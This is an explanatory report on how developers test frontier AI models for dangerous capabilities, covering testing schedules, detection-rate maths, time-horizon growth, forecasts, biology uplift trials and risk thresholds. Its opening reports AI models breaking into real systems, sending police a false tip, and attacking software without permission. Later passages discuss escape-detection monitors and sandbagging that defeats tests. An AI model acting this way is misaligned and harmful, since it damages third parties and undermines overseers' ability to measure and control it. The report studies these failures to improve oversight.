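| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system | January 2026 | Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR | About seven months |
| Three Claude models broke into three organizations' systems | April 2026, for the earliest | Anthropic searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months, for the earliest |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic examined its test logs | 72 days |
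| Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organizations | 25 July 2026 | AISI's network security raised an alarm | Three days |
| Users solved historical ciphers with GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released it | Users published their solutions | Two weeks |

In the four cases of misconduct, the testers' own records contained the evidence from the start, and the delay in finding it depended on when somebody examined them. To shorten that delay, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person. The program would probably not have stopped the false police tip, because that model was supposed to be online. In October, the company switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations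 until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

After Mythos 5 surprised AISI by attacking software that other people rely on, AISI built a test for this behavior. In September, it put GPT-6 Astra in simulated situations where the model could launch similar attacks. Astra did so without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Testers can now repeat this check on every new model, though nobody had thought to run it before July.

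### What a calendar can fix

A scheduled check corrects an earlier miss only if something has changed since, for example because the testers have better tools, a larger budget, or a newly discovered danger to test for. If they repeat the same weak setup every quarter, they will probably get the same low score. Extra attempts also accumulate slowly, so after four quarterly rounds of 300 attempts, testers would still have an 89 percent chance of missing an ability that works once in 10,000 tries.

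Deadlines can make elicitation worse, which was one reason Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024. Scheduled testing works best for abilities that testers already know how to elicit, because the main danger there is that nobody will test for them.

Red-teaming is better at correcting a poor setup, because different people try different approaches and are less likely to fail for the same reason. Palisade set out to refute other people's low scores on a benchmark, and needed only weeks of work and familiar techniques to do it. Before relying on a score, developers could pay a second team to try to beat it. AISI tried a version of this in November 2024, when it offered bounties for new tests and for software that helps agents perform better.

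Open-ended red-teaming can also find unlisted dangers if someone on the team thinks of them and has the expertise to recognize them. A team of hackers probably wouldn't have discovered the ciphers, and a team of historians might overlook a new way to attack a power grid. A red team also wouldn't necessarily have prevented the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, which happened during attempts to measure hacking. Preventing those required secure test environments and prompt reading of the logs.

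Neither method is likely to reveal an ability that seldom works, that a model conceals, or that depends on tools nobody has built yet. If testers miss an ability because it seldom works, a developer that monitors its model's use may still notice someone trying to exploit it, since one dangerous success could take about 10,000 attempts. The developer can't monitor those attempts if it has published the weights, because they then take place on other people's computers.

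## How far capabilities move between checks

Even a test that reveals everything a model can do applies only to that model on the day of the test. By the next check, the developer may have trained it further, connected it to better tools or replaced it. Scheduled checks can keep up with dangerous abilities only if those abilities grow slowly and steadily enough, and if testers have suitable tests ready for the levels that models are about to reach.

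### The chance of missing a crossing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, present a simple mathematical model of testing. They place every AI system on a single scale of danger, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. The system's true level at time t is y_t, and y∗ is the threshold that decision-makers care about. Testers cannot observe y_t directly, so they use the highest level that any test has detected as their estimate.

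The quality of the tests is r(u), the test sensitivity, which is the rate at which tests detect danger around level u. It is high where testers have many good tests and zero where they have none. To miss a crossing, the tests have to fail at every level between the threshold and the system's true level. In a thin slice of the scale with width du, they succeed with probability r(u)du. Multiplying together the chances of failure in all the slices gives:

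P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y∗ to y_t

With a threshold of 5 and a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the chance that a system reaches level 10 undetected is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8 percent. Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators lacked the resources to build new tests for levels above 6, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 there. The exponent becomes −(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = −0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to 41 percent. With a threshold of 8, where few tests exist, the chance would be exp(−0.1 × 2), or 82 percent.

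The researchers also calculate how late the alarm comes, assuming that danger rises by one level per step of time.

| Threshold | Test sensitivity | Chance of missing the crossing by level 10 | Average delay, if the tests catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 at every level | Almost 0 | 0.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 5 | 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
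| 5 | 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 steps |
| 8 | 0.1 above level 6 | 82% | About 1 step |

The average delay in noticing a crossing can mislead because it includes only the crossings that testers caught. When the weaker tests get worse above level 6, testers catch few of the late crossings, and the average falls from 1.5 to 1.3 steps. A developer that judged its testing by this average might think the testing had improved.

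Bova and colleagues identify two ways testing can fail. In the first, estimated danger falls further behind actual danger as systems become more capable. If sensitivity stays constant at k, the gap settles at about 1/k, which is half a level for a sensitivity of 2 and two levels for 0.5, but it widens quickly once systems outgrow the well-tested range. In the second, testers concentrate on levels below the threshold, so they notice late or never that a system has crossed it.

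Moving all the tests to the higher levels would delay detection and give testers little warning that the threshold was near. If the sensitivity were 0.1 up to level 6 and 2 above it, testers would still catch nearly every crossing eventually, but the average delay would grow from 0.5 to about 1.4 steps. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

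The same formula applies to a safety buffer. If the alarm is set at level 3 and the real danger starts at level 5, tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 have a 63 percent chance of raising the alarm in time, compared with 98 percent for tests with a sensitivity of 2. Checking more often would not make up for the lower sensitivity, because Bova and colleagues assume that repeating an old test on an equally capable system gives the same result.

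These numbers are illustrative, and the researchers say the sensitivity of any real set of tests is hard to work out. A single scale also can't represent a model that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology. The calculation leaves out false alarms, so it can't help a developer decide when an alarm is too sensitive. It also assumes that tests at different levels fail independently, but a model that deliberately underperformed could make them all fail. Comparing the cases is more useful than looking at any one percentage, and it suggests that developers should have good tests for levels well above a threshold as well as for the threshold itself.

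### How long a buffer lasts

To convert steps into months, a developer needs a measure of how quickly models improve. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs for the task, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months, they will have grown by a factor of:

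2^(t / 3.6)

Only ten months earlier, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the long-run doubling time at about 196 days, or six and a half months. The table compares the two speeds for a developer with a fourfold safety buffer.

| Time between checks | Growth at the long-run speed | Growth at the November 2026 speed | What remains of a fourfold buffer at the November speed |
|---|---|---|---|
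| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 4.2 months |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 1.2 months |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 10 times | Nothing: it ran out after 7.2 months |

If a model falls just short of the alarm at one check, the developer is safe only if:

time between checks + time to test + time to add safeguards ≤ time the buffer lasts

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails and people have to check whether the model cheated. If testing takes two weeks, a developer that checks every six months would have about three weeks left to put safeguards in place, while one that checks quarterly would have more than three and a half months.

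A developer that chose yearly checks based on the long-run trend would have stayed just within a fourfold buffer, but at the November speed its models' capabilities would grow tenfold between checks. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated the doubling time at roughly 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, so yearly checks would have become inadequate gradually, with no single event to prompt a review. A trigger tied to measured progress, such as the fourfold rise in effective compute in Anthropic's first policy, avoids this problem if it measures the right thing.

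The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons of individual models were less certain. A systematic error in those completion times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a developer underestimated its model's horizon by that much, a fourfold buffer would last less than three months.

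### Time horizons and danger

METR's time horizons are based mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with answers that a computer can check, so they don't measure danger. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and agents did worse on messier tasks. A chatbot might learn to write much longer programs in a year and improve only slightly at guiding a novice through laboratory work. No one has established how many doublings of the time horizon separate a harmless biology assistant from a dangerous one.

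Recent evidence suggests that progress has been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training, but judgment has improved less. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

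Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of how models will perform in office work. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker who breaks into a system often gets the kind of clear feedback that METR's tasks provide.

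Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. For those systems, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A fourfold buffer could therefore be a large improvement at one point on the scale and trivial at another. The schedule in the table shows how to do the calculation, but a developer would need a separate measure of growth for each danger it wants to detect.

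### Waiting for a reason to test

After-the-fact testing starts when someone notices something suspicious, instead of at the next check. Time horizons grow only about 9 percent during two weeks of testing, but they can grow much more before testing starts. Anthropic took about seven months to notice that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system, and at the November speed, horizons grow nearly fourfold in that time.

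An incident sometimes reveals a problem before the next scheduled check would. If a model gains an ability at a random moment, the next quarterly check is on average six weeks away, and the next six-monthly check is three months away. OpenAI needed only a few days to assess Astra's hacking ability once it had reason to look. Developers can therefore benefit from testing after incidents as well as on a schedule. Relying on incidents alone would be risky, because an ability that nobody has used yet may not cause one.

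Release also lets many more people test a model, without a launch deadline. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but doubt that it leads to quick corrections before somebody sees a concrete hazard. Outside testers have to split their time between the released model and the next one, and companies that compete to appear safe may prefer tests of risks that shrink as models improve. METR's experience partly supports the point about time. In May 2026, its public list of time horizons still lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and METR says it can't promise to cover every important release.

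### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

A schedule based on average growth will fail if an ability appears all at once. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022 when they described "emergent abilities". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model's performance on such a task stays at chance level up to a certain scale, then rises well above it. Early examples included multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly, as *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts.

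Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. If an answer has ten parts and a model gets credit only when every part is right, a model that gets each part right half the time will pass about 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per part it will pass about 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it will pass about 60 percent of the time. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

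*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the way tests are scored explains some reported jumps in capability but not all of them. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, and inside models during single training runs.

For safety, the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the relevant one. A novice who gets nine of ten laboratory steps right may still have no weapon, so the danger could rise abruptly even if every skill improves smoothly. But Schaeffer's argument also suggests that testers who measure how often a model gets each step right may detect the growing danger while the score for the whole task is still close to zero.

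Chance can also affect when a capability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined models of five sizes, each trained ten times from different random starting points. It builds on an earlier finding that models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail completely, depending on the starting point, and that larger models are more likely to succeed. Some abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned which parts of a text to attend to. If chance has a similar effect in frontier models, a developer that repeats a training run can't assume the new model has the same abilities as the one it tested. However, the largest model in the study had only 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

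An ability that appears abruptly may still be predictable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random starting points, and tried to predict when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Models first develop a simpler component that looks back at the previous word or symbol. When this component formed predicted the order in which the models learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be perfect). It typically gave 975 training steps of warning, or about 15 percent of the run. The best rule based on the model's overall training error predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

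Howe then tried to break the method by inventing a language in which the simpler component was useful for other reasons. The alarm went off falsely in all ten runs where the model couldn't learn induction. A rule that also required early signs of the ability itself raised no false alarms in those runs. These results are the best support so far for watching for precursors, which Apollo Research proposed for dangerous capabilities in general, but they come from very small models and an ability whose precursor researchers already knew. Nobody has identified a comparable component for designing a weapon. Even if someone did, a warning that came 15 percent of a training run ahead would give about two weeks in a three-month run.

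### How good the forecasts have been

Most forecasts of frontier models ignore their internal workings and extrapolate from performance. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used two steps. They first fitted a straight line to predict a leading model's general quality from its release date, using ratings from a website where people choose between two models' answers. They then converted the rating, z, into a predicted score with an S-shaped curve:

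score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The constants a and b come from earlier models' results. The curve is flat near 0 and 100 percent and steep in the middle, so the score can rise rapidly while quality grows steadily. When the researchers tested the method on past results from 38 models, its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points.

A survey collected similar forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared these forecasts with what happened.

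| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking exercises (Cybench) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| Open-ended machine learning research (RE-Bench, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | No forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
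| Very difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | No forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast of 0.73 assumed weak elicitation, so it was bound to be low. For software and hacking, the table shows Pimpale's forecasts for well-elicited models. Both groups slightly overestimated progress in software and badly underestimated it in hacking, the benchmark in the table closest to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI thinks that some forecasters failed to extrapolate the existing trend and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

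The survey's forecasters also did poorly on biology. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Forecasters had not expected models to give so much help to people with only basic training. They did better on cybersecurity and autonomy, where they gave 60 and 65 percent chances to increases that also occurred. All these questions were about OpenAI's classifications, so forecasters could have been wrong because they misjudged the company as well as its models.

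An accurate yearly forecast can also hide a large jump within the year. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent in a single step. If a developer had checked quarterly and set an alarm at 10 percent, its model's score could have gone from far below the alarm to far above it between two checks.

Professional forecasters have done no better. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) answered questions on AI and other global risks. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached that level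 in July 2025. On the 38 questions with known answers, across all subjects, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

Forecasts don't all err in the same direction. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

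Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how hard it can be even to grade a forecast. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from five for the previous leader, and Cotra decided the prediction was much too low. But METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the November rate of progress, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than a year. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks. The January forecast may therefore have been quite good, though the change of tasks prevents an exact comparison.

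A developer can reasonably use a forecast to schedule a check earlier, but a forecast is a poor reason to postpone a check because the forecasts for hacking and biology were wrong.

### Models in use before anyone outside has them

The growth estimates above come from publicly available models. Developers often use more capable ones internally, and many frontier safety frameworks focus on testing before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. But a powerful AI model can endanger other people before release, through theft, misuse by an employee, or the model's pursuit of unintended goals.

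A check just before release comes too late for all three risks. A company can withdraw a product to stop customers from misusing it, and can order its staff to stop using a model. But the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, and that risk lasts for as long as the company stores them. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they train more powerful models, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it. At a minimum, METR wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

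Internal use may also shorten the time between one dangerous level and the next. METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. If time horizons began to double twice as fast as they did in November, a fourfold buffer would last 3.6 months. A quarterly check followed by two weeks of testing would leave only a few days to add safeguards.

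Earlier tests have drawbacks. A model still in training may gain abilities after the test, so the developer has to repeat the work. Researchers also have to wait for the test before they can use the model. Early tests can also miss problems that appear only in long tasks, as OpenAI's did with its long-horizon model. METR supports keeping pre-release tests as well, since they can prevent harm by outside users.

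## Whether anyone can tell that a threshold has been crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to some models without having established that any of them had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The models had clearly come close, and Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, though it couldn't make a strong argument that it was high either. Tests of a model in this grey zone can't show whether it is above or below the threshold. Stronger elicitation and more frequent checks may not help, because people can agree on a model's score and still disagree about how dangerous the model is.

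The first version of Anthropic's policy specified tests in advance. From October 2024, the policy instead required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. An inconclusive result therefore counted against the model. If the policy had required proof of danger, the same evidence would have let Anthropic release the models without the extra protections.

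### Why passing an easy test proves little

Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests. A model must be able to pass these tests to be dangerous, but passing them is far from sufficient, just as knowing how each chess piece moves is not enough to play well.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a result should change testers' minds. Suppose they start with a probability P that a model has crossed the line. If a model over the line would get a certain result with probability a, and a model under it would get the same result with probability b, the revised probability is:

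P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b)

The table uses invented figures and starts from a P of 10 percent.

| Result | Chance of this result if the model is over the line | Chance if it is under the line | Revised probability that it is over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy test | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| Fails an easy test | 5% | 40% | 1.4% |
| Passes a hard test | 60% | 2% | 77% |
| Fails a hard test | 40% | 98% | 4.3% |

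Failing the easy test is very reassuring, but passing it raises the probability of danger only from 10 to 15 percent. As models improve, they stop failing easy tests, so developers lose their main source of reassurance and gain little evidence of danger.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, which it doesn't name, to get better evidence, and found the results ambiguous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind at the time, which the Frontier Model Forum partly funded. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind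 and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know each person's group. The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

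With only nine successes in all, this is weak evidence that the models didn't help. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut novices' chances by three-quarters or multiplied them by 2.6. Other measures were more favorable to the models. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate also included no effect.

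The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

The result wouldn't show whether a model had crossed even a numerical threshold. Karnofsky's example was a model that gives a malicious person more than a 10 percent chance of succeeding. Four successes among 77 people is about 5 percent, but in so small a group the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13 percent. The comparison is also rough. Hong and colleagues made success easier than it would be in reality by supplying a working laboratory and letting people do the tasks separately, but they allowed only eight weeks,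 while Karnofsky's attacker has six months.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image to them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

By the time a trial like this ends, its models are out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the last session, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before it. The researchers published their results on 18 February 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced its threshold decision on the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic cites this delay as a major reason its own evidence remains ambiguous. A large trial can still show whether quick tests predict what novices can do, but it can't assess each new model in time.

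### Tests that would be alarming to pass

When a model passes a test, developers have usually responded by writing a slightly harder one. They can reasonably object that a model that knows the facts might be unable to correct a failed experiment, or that a model that can correct one might still be a poor teacher for someone who doesn't know what to ask. But if developers keep adding tests, a model could reach a dangerous level of capability before anyone has a test that would convince a skeptic.

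The alternative is to begin with the most drastic response, such as a pause, and ask what result would justify it. For biology, the test might be a controlled trial in which non-experts have to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding a method and buying the equipment. The trial by Hong and colleagues came fairly close to this, but it didn't require participants to obtain materials or combine the steps. Karnofsky's limit evals apply the same idea. The hard test in the table is informative because a model below the threshold almost never passes it.

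A hard test still needs a pass mark, and people could easily disagree about whether 5 percent of novices succeeding should be enough to cause alarm, or 50 percent. They would have to settle this before the trial, and also decide what to do if novices did well both with and without the model. That result would be alarming, but restricting the model would do little about it.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights propose standard criteria for such decisions. The criteria specify who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the test must cover, and how large an improvement counts as "material uplift". Their study had usable data from 527 participants, who wrote plans that nobody carried out. Some worked with a search engine, some with an unreleased model, and some first without the model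 and then with it. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10 percent of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. The model met the criterion for expert-level instruction if at least 10 percent of the sampled material earned that rating. It did so in all four areas, with between 19 and 69 percent, but gave material uplift in only one, radiological weapons. In the other three, a test of the model's answers would have led to a warning that the comparison between people did not support. Amazon added protections, tested again and found that the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

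Because the researchers fixed the criteria before collecting data, they couldn't reinterpret "material" afterwards. But the criteria also reflect a judgment about which error is worse. Requiring a large, significant improvement in two separate comparisons will raise few false alarms and miss more real dangers. In the chemical part of the study, for example, the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans, but not enough to meet the standard. Experts' scores for written plans are also a weaker measure than completed laboratory work.

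### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, using assessments it called "more subjective than we would like".

The main assessment was a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent. Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them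 and concluded that they had been considering a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, though one never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but noted that contacting only those employees could bias the results.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the scheduled assessment. METR had run its own tests on the model, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research. Public use therefore helped settle a question that the assessment had left open, but only after the model was released.

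Anthropic had also prepared for an unclear answer. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. When it launched the previous model, Anthropic had promised a report on sabotage risks for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one on Opus 4.6 with its decision. The uncertainty mattered less because the company did much of the required work anyway.

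Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold with the one based on doubling the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic reworded in April and again in July. Under the July wording, Anthropic's models meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also meet it if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The pace must be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

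The newer wording depends less on employees' opinions about what a model might do. But Anthropic now has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. A measured doubling might also come too late to serve as a warning, so the policy lets the company count a doubling it expects. When Anthropic declared in its share-offering filing that it had met the threshold, it relied partly on models it had not yet built.

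### OpenAI's ratings and a clearer case

OpenAI raised its rating for biological and similar weapons to High in 2025. In cybersecurity, its definition of High includes a model that automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) record in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. To reach the next level, Critical, a model must succeed against many hardened systems without human help. People could disagree about whether a particular target was hardened, or how many systems count as "many".

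Even so, OpenAI resolved this uncertainty quickly. In August 2026, it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and by 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra was.

Tests are probably clearer in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a protected system has performed most of the dangerous act, and testers can watch it do so within hours. In biology, they have to draw conclusions from substitutes for the dangerous act. But even in cybersecurity, estimating how much damage criminals would do with the ability requires assumptions about the criminals and their targets.

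OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, lists separate tests for High and Critical ability in biology, as well as tests for Critical ability in cybersecurity and High ability in AI self-improvement. A grey zone in biology could therefore recur at the Critical level, where the safeguards cost more.

A verdict also depends on whose threshold testers apply, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Jackson and colleagues found that Amazon's critical level concerns a moderately skilled person who can discover valuable flaws and automate attacks on them. One of Magic's criteria is a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws.

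### Thresholds on risk

A capability threshold leaves out much of what determines the danger, including how many people want to do harm and how well others can defend themselves. Developers could instead limit the risk itself. A company might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because the limits refer directly to the harm people want to avoid. Risk limits also let a company compare very different dangers. A company that measures its risks in expected deaths can avoid spending heavily on a small biological risk while neglecting a larger one from hacking.

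Someone has to estimate the risk. Suppose ten groups a year try to cause a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The model adds $20 billion to the expected yearly damage (10 × 0.002 × $1 trillion). If there is only one such group, and the model raises its chance by 0.02 percentage points, it adds $200 million. Changing two uncertain inputs by a factor of ten each changes the estimate a hundredfold.

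Past incidents provide little data for choosing between such figures. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about potential attackers. A company under pressure to declare a model safe could exploit this uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different outside experts to estimate separate stages of an attack, so that no one person controls the final number. For now, they recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead.

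Jackson and colleagues want to use Bayesian networks to make the estimates more systematic. A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected causes and effects, in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. In their example of phishing, the items could include how convincing a model's messages are, how many messages criminals send and how many get past email filters. Results from benchmarks, red-teaming and real attacks would each update part of the diagram, and therefore the estimate of harm. People could then see whether they disagreed about the model or about the filters. Where evidence is thin, though, the probabilities would still come from expert judgment.

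### Acting on a small probability

A developer can decide sensibly what to do in the grey zone without first finding out whether the model is over the line. Let P again be the probability that it is. Let C_false be the cost of adding safeguards or delaying when the model is under the line, and C_miss the extra harm from failing to act when it is over. The expected cost of an unnecessary response is (1 − P) × C_false, and the expected cost of a miss is P × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when:

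P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when P is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. The next table applies this rule to the invented test results from earlier and adds a model that passes the easy test but fails the hard one.

| Result | Probability that the model is over the line | If a miss costs 5 times a false alarm (act above 17%) | If it costs 20 times (act above 5%) | If it costs 100 times (act above 1%) |
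|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy test | 1.4% | Wait | Wait | Act |
| Fails the hard test | 4.3% | Wait | Wait | Act |
| Passes the easy test, fails the hard one | 6.7% | Wait | Act | Act |
| Passes the easy test | 15% | Wait | Act | Act |
| Passes the hard test | 77% | Act | Act | Act |

In the middle column, a model that passes the easy test is still probably harmless, but this ambiguous result is enough to justify acting. Someone who refuses to act until the probability reaches 95 percent is in effect treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to defend when a miss could lead to a pandemic.

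The rule also allows for a graded response, because some safeguards are more burdensome than others. If a miss would be 200 times as bad as an unnecessary filter but only 20 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the developer should install the filter at a probability of about 0.5 percent and pause at about 5 percent. Anthropic's conduct fits this fairly well. It adopted the ASL-3 protections on uncertain evidence and found the burden reasonable, but it dropped its promise to meet much more burdensome requirements at higher levels.

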